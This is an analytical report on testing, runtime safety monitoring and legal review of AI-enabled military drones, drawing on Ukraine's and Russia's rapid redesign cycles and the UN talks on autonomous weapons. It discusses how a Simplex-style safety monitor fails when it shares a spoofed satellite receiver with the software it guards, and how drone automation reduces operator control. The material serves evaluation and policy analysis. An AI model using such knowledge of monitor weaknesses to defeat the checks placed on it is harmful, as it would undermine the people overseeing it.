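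The Simplex architecture suits fielded systems particularly well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) cites a 1998 paper on using it to upgrade control systems safely while they run. If an update changes only the complex part, the trusted part keeps its earlier approval, and testers mainly have to confirm that the trusted part can still take over.

The drone's monitor could check position, time and fuel. If the new software steers the drone towards the edge of the permitted area, the safe controller turns it round and flies it to a waiting point. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and needs 10 seconds to turn away will cover up to 300 metres, so the monitor must step in 300 metres inside the boundary. In an area two kilometres square, the new software can then use less than half the area. Testers can reduce the margin if they measure the turn more precisely,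 but if they make it too small, the drone could leave the permitted area before it finishes turning.

The US Department of Defense says that if a system has a validated runtime assurance component, the rest of the system can be certified on weaker evidence. That is reasonable for dangers the monitor can detect. If the new version heads out of the area on 5 per cent of missions and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those exits, the drone will get out on 1 mission in 2,000. However, multiplying the two rates works only if the new version and the monitor fail independently. If both rely on the same satellite receiver and a jammer feeds it a false position, the monitor will miss every exit that the false position causes.

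Duplicating a component gives little protection against a flaw in its design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that copies share, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. Similarly, *GURU* (2026) reports that operating experience in the nuclear industry points to software faults shared by all identical copies as the main concern, and that diverse designs are the established defence.

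A more serious limit for weapons is that the monitor can enforce only rules that a simple component can check. It can tell whether the drone is inside a boundary, but not whether a netted truck is carrying ammunition or families. If a simple, verifiable component could recognise a lawful target, the drone would not need the complex one. Runtime assurance therefore protects people outside the permitted area far better than people inside it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where most of this work has focused on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, and less on whether a decision still allows the car to complete its mission within its restrictions.

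Several drones are harder to protect than one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that safety then depends on how independent controllers interact as well as on each one's decisions. For example, two drones that turn back at the same moment could head for the same waiting point. The department lists other difficulties, including the extra computing load, the additional testing and defining the safe boundary.

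### Testing people and software together

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technical product's performance and reliability, not on how operators use it. A software change can alter that use as well as the product's performance and reliability.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that the "system" under test should include the people whose actions affect its performance. They note that an AI with 95 per cent reliability may do worse in use than one with 90 per cent if people find the first one's mistakes much harder to correct. For example, if each makes 1,000 proposals, and operators catch a fifth of the first system's 50 mistakes but four-fifths of the second's 100, then 40 mistakes remain with the first and 20 with the second.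 Testers who measured only the software would choose the first system, even though it performs worse in use.

Operators can also overrule the machine when it is right. Helmer and colleagues say that evaluators often leave this out and seldom test the common assumption that a person will step in to correct errors. Retraining a model puts that assumption in doubt because the model then makes new kinds of mistakes.

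The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four test frameworks together, covering the AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) says the human-systems framework evaluates whether the AI helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. A more accurate model could fail this test if operators made worse decisions with it. CDAO adds that generative AI makes it even more important to evaluate people and AI as a unit. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion to the guidebook on autonomous systems, also calls for tests of human-machine teaming and of whether people trust the system to the right degree, and warns of costly rework without them.

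The main obstacle is a shortage of human participants. Testers can run software through millions of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems. Simulated operators can't yet replace them because no validated model of human behaviour exists for this purpose.

Testers can learn more from a small group of operators by planting mistakes in the drone's proposals. If the drone makes one wrong proposal in 1,000, ten operators may never see one in a two-day trial. If operators caught 59 planted mistakes out of 59, that would support the claim that they catch at least 95 per cent, and ten operators could attempt six each. Each person's six results are not fully independent, so the claim is somewhat weaker than the formula suggests. So many mistakes also keep operators alert, and they may well look less carefully in service after 900 correct proposals in a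 row. To check for this, testers can hide a few mistakes in long, dull sessions, but they may not have time.

Helmer and colleagues also want testers to explain the results to the people who decide on the drone's use. A commander who hears "30 trials, no failures" may think the drone is nearly perfect. A more useful summary is that it could still fail one time in eleven.

### Testing near the front

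Few units have a test range nearby. A unit behind the front may have to test in a closed field, with a couple of trucks under captured netting as targets. The US Department of Defense suggests using cheaper substitute platforms. A small commercial aircraft carrying the drone's camera and computer could show whether the model recognises the trucks, but not how the real drone flies its approach. The department also warns that tests on simplified equipment can miss interactions in the full system.

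The enemy may watch field tests. If it sees drones circling netted trucks on the fifth day of the response, it can start work on another disguise five days before the new version reaches every unit. If it needs 21 days to find one, as assumed earlier, the drone would work properly for 16 of every 26 days instead of 21 of every 31, a fall from 68 to 62 per cent. That loss is modest, and probably worth accepting for flights that could expose a dangerous fault. Testers can reduce it by doing as much of the testing as possible indoors.

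In combat, testers also often lack ground truth, or reliable knowledge of what a target was. Footage might show a truck-shaped object under a net, and nobody may ever find out what it was. If testers use operators' past approvals as the correct answers, they build the operators' mistakes into the test. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors about 2 per cent of the time, twenty times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the testers may be trying to confirm. Analysts can save effort by checking only the images on which the old and new versions disagree. This shows which version is better, but it won't find mistakes that both versions make.

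The testers are usually the drone's own operators, between shifts. Their tiredness makes the trials more realistic, since tired people will use the new version, but it also makes poor results hard to interpret. The trials also take up their sleeping time, and they may want the update to pass because they need it. A unit can rotate a few operators out of duty for the trials and test them both rested and at the end of a shift. If they catch planted mistakes only when rested, the unit needs shorter shifts or a different design.

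The evaluators may depend on the developer. The engineers who retrained the model are often the only people who can run the tests or read the logs, and their company may have promised a fix by a certain date. The US Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators to separate the evaluation from the developer's goals. But it also recommends a single test team, which weakens that separation because people who work together every day find it harder to fail each other's work. Proposed cuts to the department's test office would leave fewer outside evaluators.

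The developer can still run the tests, but someone outside the company should set the pass marks before the results arrive and hold back recent images that the engineers have never seen. CDAO warns that testers will almost certainly divide their data wrongly the first time, and advises them to save some for later. The reserve shrinks with use, because engineers who learn which images the model failed on will train it on them. An evaluator at home can receive the logs over a secure link and refuse the release, if the contract gives the force a right to them.

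## Legal review of a changed weapon

An eight-day test programme shows how a new version of the drone behaves, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the force may legally use a weapon that behaves that way. Lawyers have usually made this judgement once, shortly before a force adopts the weapon. If the weapon changes every week, the force also needs a way to decide when a lawyer must review it again.

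### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty covers weapons the state buys as well as those it builds.

A few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS mentions autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. Most weapons are lawful only in some uses. The surveillance-and-strike drone, for example, may be lawful against military trucks in open desert but unlawful over a crowded town.

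The reviewer does not have to imagine every misuse of a weapon. According to Kwik, many lawyers assess only its normal expected use at the time of the review. The approval is then only as clear as the description of that use. If the use is recorded only as "attacks on vehicles", nobody can tell later whether the approval covered attacks in towns.

Many states review a weapon at several points during its development, so that engineers can correct an unlawful design early or the ministry can abandon it. But Kwik describes overall implementation as low, and few states publish how they conduct reviews.

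### States outside the protocol

Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States and Türkiye are not parties. Other states might have a similar duty under customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Kwik sees growing agreement on a basic customary duty to make sure a force can use its weapons lawfully, though lawyers often consider this duty narrower than the one in Article 36.

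States disagree about the legal status of weapon reviews. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate called weapon review an emerging standard of international law. He or she added that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures, while some parties to it have none. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said that it accepted the text on legal reviews, but not as proof of a customary rule that binds every state, according to another United Nations transcript.

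A state outside the protocol may therefore review its weapons carefully and still deny that the law requires these reviews. The dispute matters even more after a weapon enters service, because Kwik finds little basis in Article 36 for a continuing duty to review, and less in the narrower customary rule.

### When a modification calls for a new review

Kwik quotes the published rules of three states. The table applies their wording to three situations: engineers retrain the drone's classifier, a commander wants to use an unchanged drone over a town, and a unit discovers a fault that was there from the start.

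| State | What calls for a new review | Retrained classifier | Use over a town | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2018) | Adaptations and modifications of existing weapons | Yes | Probably not | No |
| United Kingdom (2016) | Any change in a system's use or capability | Yes, if its capability changes | Yes | Probably not |
| Belgium (2018) | Relevant new information after the first review | Yes, if the new test results are relevant | Yes, if the first review did not consider towns | Yes |

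The British rule is the clearest about new uses, and the Belgian rule is the only one that plainly covers new knowledge. Kwik cites the Belgian rule as an example of reviews during development, but the sentence he quotes isn't limited to development. A force that wanted to cover all three situations could combine the British and Belgian wording.

Kwik also cites the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews to support reviewing weapons throughout development and again after modifications. Under the guide, reviewers can attach conditions to an approval, so they can approve the drone for the desert but not for the town. The force then writes those conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures.

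None of the three rules, as Kwik quotes them, sets a minimum size for a change that requires review. Read literally, "any change" in capability would require legal review of almost every software update. In Geneva, the British delegation proposed a narrower test for autonomous weapons, under which states would review modifications that have a "material" impact on targeting functions or anticipated effects. It said that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with this standard.

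### Why software strains the rule

Software changes to a weapon are harder to notice and date than a physical change, such as fitting a larger warhead to a missile. Many small software changes may follow one another without any of them looking like a new weapon. Some researchers fear that if a model keeps learning in use, its legal review could become invalid as soon as the force switches it on.

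Kwik thinks this fear is often overstated, because changing individual weights does not fundamentally change a model's behaviour. That is reasonable when only a few weights change, but retraining adjusts many at once and can introduce new mistakes, as Ricci and colleagues found. Lawyers therefore need to know how the behaviour changed, which they cannot learn from the number of altered weights or lines of code.

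A force can freeze the model between approved updates, so that it at least knows when each change was made. Under a related safeguard in the expert group's December draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning. But a frozen model adapts less well to a changing enemy. Freezing also does nothing about hidden faults like the one in Kwik's clothing case, and a rule limited to modifications would miss those faults too.

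### Kwik's Iterative Review

Kwik's answer is to keep the legal review open after the weapon enters service. He adapts the idea from work on certifying AI, and compares it with practice in commercial software and drug certification. Iterative Review has four attributes:

- Provisional: the finding is what the reviewer reasonably believes on the information available, and the weapon may still have unknown faults.
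- Longitudinal: the review has no fixed end and continues after the force adopts the weapon.
- Adaptive: reviewers revise their findings as data arrive from the field, and any new restriction takes effect without undue delay.
- Proactive: reviewers collect those data themselves instead of waiting for incident reports or complaints.

In the clothing case, Kwik doubts that reviewers would find the drones unlawful in every use, because the fault was so rare. They could instead prohibit the drones in regions where people commonly wear clothes with distinctive patterns. He thinks it would be reasonable to revoke the approval of the targeting adviser that responded to urgent prompts.

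Kwik points out that a state would not ordinarily reconsider the legality of a rocket because one malfunctioned in freak weather. This reasoning applies less well to a drone's software, because every drone running the same model has the same fault and will repeat it whenever the conditions recur.

Kwik concedes that Iterative Review is a recommendation about what the law should be, not a statement of existing law. Article 36 refers to study, development, acquisition and adoption, and it is hard to read those words as imposing a duty that continues after adoption. Commanders still have their own duties. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations, and Kwik argues that this would require precautions in the clothing case even if nobody reopened the review.

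#### Approval without a guarantee

Iterative Review allows a force to field a weapon before anyone can guarantee that it is lawful. Kwik accepts that this tension will probably never disappear, but argues that lawyers already disagree about how much certainty Article 36 demands, and that a reasonable belief that the weapon is lawful, based on the available information, is consistent with the article's spirit.

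Kwik's reply is persuasive as far as the evidence goes. After 30 trials without a failure, the drone could still fail almost one time in ten, and calling the approval final would not make it more reliable. The greater danger is that a reviewer under pressure will approve a poorly tested weapon because the finding can be corrected later. Kwik assumes that forces act in good faith and have already done the required testing. A force can make abuse harder by limiting the first approval to the conditions tested and giving it an expiry date.

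#### The burden on poorer states

Reviewers need a steady supply of field data, analysts to study it and lawyers to issue new findings. Kwik acknowledges that this could be a heavy burden for states with few resources, and suggests requiring manufacturers to build monitoring into their systems.

That would help with the data but not with the shortage of lawyers. If ten countries buy the same drone, each may have to assess the same update. They could share some of the work, and the expert group's December draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The British delegation thought this was the most valuable part of the paragraph on legal reviews. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A seller could give every buyer a list of changes and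 the test results without disclosing either.

#### A crisis that lasts a month

Both of Kwik's hypothetical cases unfold within a month, and he expects a revised legal review to take longer. Civilians would remain at risk in the meantime, so he relies on commanders to restrict the weapon first.

Reviewers can shorten the delay by making some decisions in advance. For example, the drone's approval could specify that its autonomous mode is suspended as soon as a credible report links it to a civilian death. The suspension would take effect the same day, and the lawyers would only have to decide when to lift it.

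### Keeping pace with weekly updates

If a full legal review takes ten working days, fully reviewing 52 updates a year would take 520 days, more than two lawyers could do in a year. If only four updates need a full review and the other 48 need two hours each, the total falls to 52 days. One legal adviser could manage that alongside other work, provided the force can reliably tell which updates need a full review.

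Conditions set in the first review are the starting point for separating updates that raise a new legal question from those that do not. For the drone, these could specify the approved classes of target, the type of terrain, the camera, the number of aircraft per operator and the highest acceptable rate of wrong matches. An update that meets all of them raises no new legal question unless it changes something the reviewer did not think to mention.

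The force therefore also needs a list of changes that always go back to the lawyer, however small the engineers think they are:

- a new class of target, or a broader definition of an existing one
- a new type of place, or one with more civilians than the tests covered
- any change to what the operator can see, refuse or stop
- any change to the weapon's physical effects
- a newly discovered fault or a credible report of harm to civilians
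- a new treaty obligation or national policy

For everything else, a short form is enough. The engineers describe the change, attach the test results and confirm that the new version meets each condition. They also compare it with the last version that had a full review, so that a series of small changes cannot add up to a large one without a full review. The adviser reads the form before the new version is released, and the unit keeps the old version until then.

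The adviser still depends on the engineers' answers. If 3 of the 48 forms are wrong and the adviser checks the full test logs behind 6 chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is about 34 per cent. It would be better to check every form that concerns target recognition or the operator's role, and sample the rest.

Finally, a commander or official has to accept the remaining risk. A lawyer can advise that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with the law in open desert, but the commander or official must decide whether the mission justifies that risk. The record should name this person and list the version approved, its known faults and the date the approval expires. Without this record, the commander and the lawyer may each later say that the other was responsible for the update's use.

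### Adding a new class of target to the drone

Suppose a commander asks engineers to add fuel tankers to the drone's targets, which have so far been military trucks. Adding a new class of target is on the list of changes that go to the legal adviser. The change would also count as a modification under the Australian rule and a change of capability under the British one. An American drone would need a new senior review.

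The change raises a different legal question from an ordinary retraining. The drone can recognise a military truck by its appearance, but a tanker that supplies an armoured brigade may look exactly like one that supplies a hospital, and only the first is a lawful target. If 200 tankers used a road in a week and 10 of them supplied the enemy, a drone that recognised tankers perfectly and attacked them all would hit civilian vehicles 95 per cent of the time, and no improvement in the classifier would change that figure.

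The adviser should therefore refuse to approve the autonomous mode for tankers. The adviser could approve attacks in the ordinary mode on condition that the operator has separate intelligence that the particular tanker is supplying enemy forces. The operator is unlikely to obtain this within the minute allowed for each proposal, so staff would have to identify the tanker before the flight.

Burning fuel can also injure people well beyond the vehicle, so the distance that protected bystanders from an attack on a truck may be too short. The adviser needs evidence about these effects before judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

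Once the adviser has approved the class, the short form is enough for a later update that helps the drone recognise tankers better at dusk, but not for a request to let the drone attack them by itself.

### Do decision-support systems need review?

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice is any of these. Kwik assumes for his analysis that such software needs review but does not try to settle the question.

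The argument against reviewing software that only gives advice is that a person makes the decision and a weapon that lawyers have already reviewed does the damage. If advice were enough to require a review, maps and spreadsheets might need one too. The argument for review is that software that proposes hundreds of targets a day can largely determine whom a force attacks, particularly when officers have little time to question it. This argument is stronger for software that proposes individual targets than for software that schedules fuel deliveries, so a force could require review only for the first kind.

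Reviewing only weapons would be awkward for the drone, because its two modes use the same recognition model. A retrained model would need legal review for the autonomous mode but perhaps not for the ordinary one, even though the same wrong match could kill the same family in either. Article 36 allows a force to do more than the minimum, so it can review both modes without waiting for lawyers to agree.

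The Geneva talks are unlikely to settle the matter because they concern only autonomous weapons. On 4 September, the chair recorded that the group's characterisation of these weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The drone would probably count as one even if a unit only ever used its ordinary mode, while a separate targeting adviser that cannot engage anything would not.

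### The UN talks after November 2026

The expert group's drafts come closest to an international rule on changed autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 text, states "should" review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects.

In September, some delegations argued that the clause on modifications duplicated the one on new weapons. Ukraine replied that the two covered different things and called the modifications clause an important safeguard. Peru also wanted to keep it. Mozambique, like Britain, preferred "material" to a vaguer threshold, and the chair used that term throughout his revised draft of 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript. He also reworded the paragraph on legal reviews because national obligations differ.

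The choice between "should" and "must" is difficult because parties to Additional Protocol I already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and "should" makes it sound optional. But "must" could suggest that other states have a duty they have never accepted. By 4 September the paragraph apparently said "must", and Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

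In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for states to negotiate the text into a binding instrument (*Box IV*, 2026). The convention's review conference did not agree to that in November, but it gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

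*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was narrowed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, reportedly because Russia objected. Since the group must work by consensus, any state can still block a binding text. The Swiss president of the conference nevertheless called the result a significant step forward.

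The talks have therefore produced no new international duty to reassess changed weapons. Even if states made the December clause on modifications binding, it would apply only when someone changes the weapon. It would not require a review when the enemy learns to jam the drone's link, when a unit gives each operator four aircraft, or when investigators find a fault that was always there. States that want to cover those cases will need their own rules, and the Belgian clause on new information is a good place to start.

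## Rapid redesign in Ukraine and the United States

Both sides in the war in Ukraine redesign their drones within weeks or months. The Pentagon has watched them closely and is trying to match their pace. Most figures about the war come from Ukraine's government or from people who work with its army. These sources have an interest in appearing fast and effective, and outsiders can seldom check their claims.

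### How long a design stays effective

The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 before being replaced. That period fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025.

Other estimates are less precise. Samuel Bendett, an American drone analyst whom CEPA cites, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, co-founder of the Dignitas Foundation, told a forum in Kyiv in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months. These estimates do not show that the pace slowed after early 2025, because one concerns how long equipment stays in use, Bendett's concerns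 the contest between drones and defences, and Berlinska's concerns the front as a whole.

A ten-day approval takes up 5 per cent of a design's life if the design lasts seven months, but 29 per cent if it lasts five weeks. Approval can take much longer than ten days. Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas Ukraine told The Strategist that a mobile drone repair workshop, which her organisation invented in early 2023, took nine months to certify, although the inventors had written the certification criteria themselves. At the pace of early 2025, equipment could have gone through six or more generations in that time.

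### From a unit's complaint to a new drone

Russian jamming cuts the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones. One remedy is to replace the radio with an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries commands and video. Russia first used these drones in spring 2024, before Ukraine did, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso. Ukraine's adoption of them shows how a change moves from the front to the factory and back.

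Soldiers' complaints can reach manufacturers directly. Many units have workshops at the front, and CSIS's *Closing the Loop* describes engineers watching their drones in use there and adjusting them, including their software, on the spot. Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026), in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, found that manufacturers also join discussion forums with soldiers, place staff in units and hire former users. Their study relies on published reports, which they acknowledge are selective because both sides control information. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation cluster, also has an official platform on which soldiers order equipment and send feedback from their phones, according to Columbia SIPA (2026).

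Soldiers can spot problems that a test of the drone alone would miss. Mykyta Puz, who handles technology for Ukraine's Azov Corps, describes one in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong and right* (2026). A company offered him a fast, reusable interceptor drone that would have looked like a Russian Shahed attack drone on radar, so Ukrainian forces would have shot it down.

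The first Ukrainian fibre-optic drones flew only 5 to 10 kilometres, Brave1's director said in Babel's *For the first time FPV drones on fiber optics were tested*. In the second trial, more than 15 manufacturers flew a course of over 20 kilometres with obstacles and a simulated approach to a target, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Developers from Brave1 conduct first tests of FPV drones on fiber optics* (2025) reported on 1 April. Several units were already fighting with fibre-optic drones by then, so the trials were extending a technology already in use. In July Brave1 tested a dozen drones, many of which could reach targets up to 40 kilometres away, Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine tests fibre-optic drones with up to 40-km range*.

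Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 write a test method for each class of drone, according to the ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. If a drone proves effective in near-combat conditions, officials begin the contract. They allocate 80 per cent of drone funding to the systems that battlefield data show to be most effective, and the rest to new technologies.

Each model also needs official approval, which Ukrainians call codification. Officials finish this within ten days if the manufacturer's papers are complete, according to the ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. From January to about the end of April 2025, they approved nearly 40 fibre-optic models, about 15 of them in April (Khomenko, 2025, *Ukraine Rolls Out 40 Fiber-Optic Drone Models Immune to Russian Electronic Warfare*). By June the total had passed 60 (Ukrainian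 Military Pages, 2025, *Over 60 Types of "Fiber-Optic" Drones Approved for Service*).

Ukrainian units with their own budgets buy what they need from the ministry's approved list. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* recommends that Americans study this arrangement. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth.

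Manufacturers doubled the range of these drones in about three months, but more than two years passed between Russia's first use of them and the National Guard's 70 per cent. Equipping a force with a redesigned drone takes much longer than redesigning it, so reviewers who look at a whole type of change, such as fibre-optic links, have more time than the figures for single designs suggest. A six-month review could still have finished before most crews had the new link.

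### Who checks the drone

Ukraine's government made it easier to get military products approved on 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Manufacturers no longer have to wait for the state to confirm that it needs a product, and they approve their own technical specifications. For drones, the manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no further state oversight, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for quality.

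Rapid redesign matters because a drone that arrives after the enemy has adapted protects nobody. Units soon stop buying drones that fly badly, are easily jammed or miss their targets. But they are unlikely to notice rare errors, such as software that mistakes one kind of civilian van for a military truck, so manufacturers have little reason to look for them.

Money and friendship also affect the unit's judgement. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that close contact between manufacturers and units, combined with commanders' freedom, creates a risk of corruption. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP) recommended a clear way for units to report how well drones work in combat, using the army's digital systems, according to its *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement*. Recorded data would be harder to manipulate than a commander's recommendation.

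Changes to a drone that already has approval follow a national standard. *Guidance from the Ministry of Defence on the appropriate timing and procedures* explains that some changes require tests and others do not. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to software. Retraining a recognition model doesn't change a drone's range, weight or payload, so a rule based on those features would not require tests of the retrained model.

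### Two to three new models a day

In 2026 Ukraine has been approving two to three new drone models a day, according to Olena Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 3–9 October (2026). Censor.NET's *Ukrainian "Sokils," "Hydras" and "Kruks"* (2026) reports that by July the ministry had approved 413 systems since the start of the year, over 30 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. That is about two a day, similar to Kryzhanivska's figure. She adds that not all the new models are innovative, so the number reflects the size of the market more than the speed of invention.

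The drone units of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, operate more than 250 drone models, according to OSW, a Polish government-funded research centre. OSW describes inconsistent operating procedures and wide differences in quality, and says Ukraine introduced new rules in December 2024 to address them. Pilots who change models often may not know how a drone will behave when it loses its link, which could weaken human control.

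Using many drone models also makes rare faults harder to find. Suppose a force makes 30,000 engagements a month and wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 engagements. If every drone is the same model, this takes about three days. If the engagements are spread evenly over 250 models and only one has the fault, it takes about 25 months, and that model will probably have left service by then. The force could find a fault in guidance software much sooner by recording which software each drone carries, because many models may share it.

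The Australian Army Research Centre reports that the industry has begun to move towards standard designs with interchangeable parts, which it says avoids a "zoo of drones". This should help testers, who could reuse evidence about a part that has not changed, but a faulty part would affect many models at once.

### Russian redesign

Kryzhanivska contrasts Ukraine's strategy with Russia's, which is to pick the most effective solutions and scale up their production. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, is the best-documented case. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* finds that Russian engineers test improvised modifications in combat, in cycles of weeks, and keep only those that work. As Ukrainian jamming improved, Russia repeatedly improved the drone's protection against it. In September 2026 a Ukrainian expert warned that Russia was still upgrading the Geran in this way,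 as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*.

One series of changes gave the Geran's operators a larger role. The first drones flew to fixed coordinates, and nobody could contact them after launch. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the device, and by early 2026 Russian operators could watch live video from a drone and redirect it in flight. As with Ukraine's fibre-optic drones, the improvisation was quick, but a standard version took about a year and a half to spread.

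By most of the NATO dimensions, Russian operators now have more control over the Geran than they did in 2022. They can see the target and call off an attack if they change their minds. They can also hunt for targets that a drone with fixed coordinates could not have found, so human control protects civilians only if the people in control want to protect them.

Russian forces have also begun using a new reconnaissance drone, Koshchei, with AI features and obstacle avoidance, according to a Ukrainian report cited in Kryzhanivska's brief of 24–30 October. The report comes from Russia's enemy and does not establish how much the drone does by itself.

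### Two answers to jamming

Fibre-optic links and automated guidance both defeat jamming, but a fibre-optic link keeps the operator connected to the drone, whereas automated guidance lets the drone finish its attack without any link.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on interviews with soldiers and developers, describes the second approach. The pilot chooses a target, then hands control to software for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. Basic versions of the software track a patch of contrast in the image. More advanced versions are trained to distinguish types of object, so they can keep tracking a target among clutter.

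| Dimension of control | Fibre-optic link | Automated final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The pilot can refuse until shortly before impact | The last choice comes before the link fails |
| Ability to influence the system | Kept, unless the fibre breaks | Lost when the link fails |
| Time | The whole flight | Only the flight before the link fails |
| Understanding of the situation | Steady video to the end | The last picture may be out of date |
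| Understanding of the system | Little to learn beyond the link itself | The pilot must know what the software is following |
| Ability to predict behaviour | Depends mainly on the pilot | Depends on what the software does if it loses the target |

Losing pilot control matters more the farther the drone is from its target when the software takes over. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds, in which a person on foot can walk about 17 metres. A pilot with a fibre-optic link could use some of that time to turn the drone away from a passer-by. If the software takes over several kilometres out, the pilot loses minutes of control.

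Automated guidance has a humanitarian argument in its favour as well as a military one. A radio-controlled drone that loses its link near the target still carries its explosive and may come down anywhere. Software that keeps the drone on its chosen target could put fewer bystanders at risk. Automated guidance compares much less favourably with a fibre-optic drone, because the pilot can control it all the way to the target.

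Kostiuk and colleagues write that human operators keep control over lethal decisions, and that most uses of AI at the front are narrow, such as tracking and navigation. If the pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only follows it, the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the software loses that vehicle behind a building and starts tracking another, the drone has in effect selected a target. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any machine with basic autonomous functions. The label therefore does not show whether a drone can select a target itself.

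According to the same study, crews choose the sensors and the type of attack before each mission, but they cannot move a guidance system to another type of drone in the field. This makes preparation an important time for crews to exercise control in advance. It also limits how a unit can respond to a fault. The unit can forbid the automatic mode or stop using the drone, but it cannot quickly fit a different system.

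A fibre-optic link does not guarantee that the pilot makes the targeting decision. The Svitlovod, a drone that Ukraine approved in 2025, has both a fibre-optic link and software that detects and recognises targets, according to Ukrainian Military Pages. Its pilot stays connected throughout but may come to rely on the software's suggestions. Armed forces adopted fibre-optic links to beat jamming, and preserving human control was a side effect. The next countermeasure to jamming may not preserve it, so the operator's role needs to be checked again each time the technology changes.

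### One operator, several drones

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason for it to automate. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* that front-line units often have 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have, and some have as few as 30 per cent.

In November the defence ministry described a system that lets an operator manage a group of cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans the routes and keeps the drones from colliding. They fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the ministry's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

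The result comes from a party to the war, and the ministry gives no starting number, no loss figures and no comparison with a unit that kept the old method. The battalion may also have received more drones that month. Still, the division of work is sensible, because the software flies the long, dull part of the route and a person takes over where a mistake would matter most.

One operator can handle several cargo drones only if they arrive one at a time. If each drone needs three minutes of the operator's attention and they arrive two minutes apart, the fourth will wait three minutes. A cargo drone can usually circle or land late, but a unit with armed drones in the same queue would be tempted to let the software finish some of the attacks. The doubled deliveries are therefore not evidence that one person could supervise several strikes.

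### What Ukraine has published about tests, law and errors

In accounts of its trials, the ministry mentions range, resistance to jamming and success against targets. It withholds technical details for security reasons, which is understandable in wartime. It gives no rate of attacks on wrong targets and does not describe any test of whether pilots can stop an attack in time. Testers may well measure both, but nobody can judge the results from these accounts.

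Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. In its answers to manufacturers, the ministry names the department that approves drones and five official acts that govern the process. These acts all concern supply, procurement or the catalogue of military goods, and the answers do not mention a legal review. This is weak evidence about whether reviews take place, since military lawyers could do them elsewhere. But a manufacturer who follows the published steps would not learn from them when a change requires another legal review.

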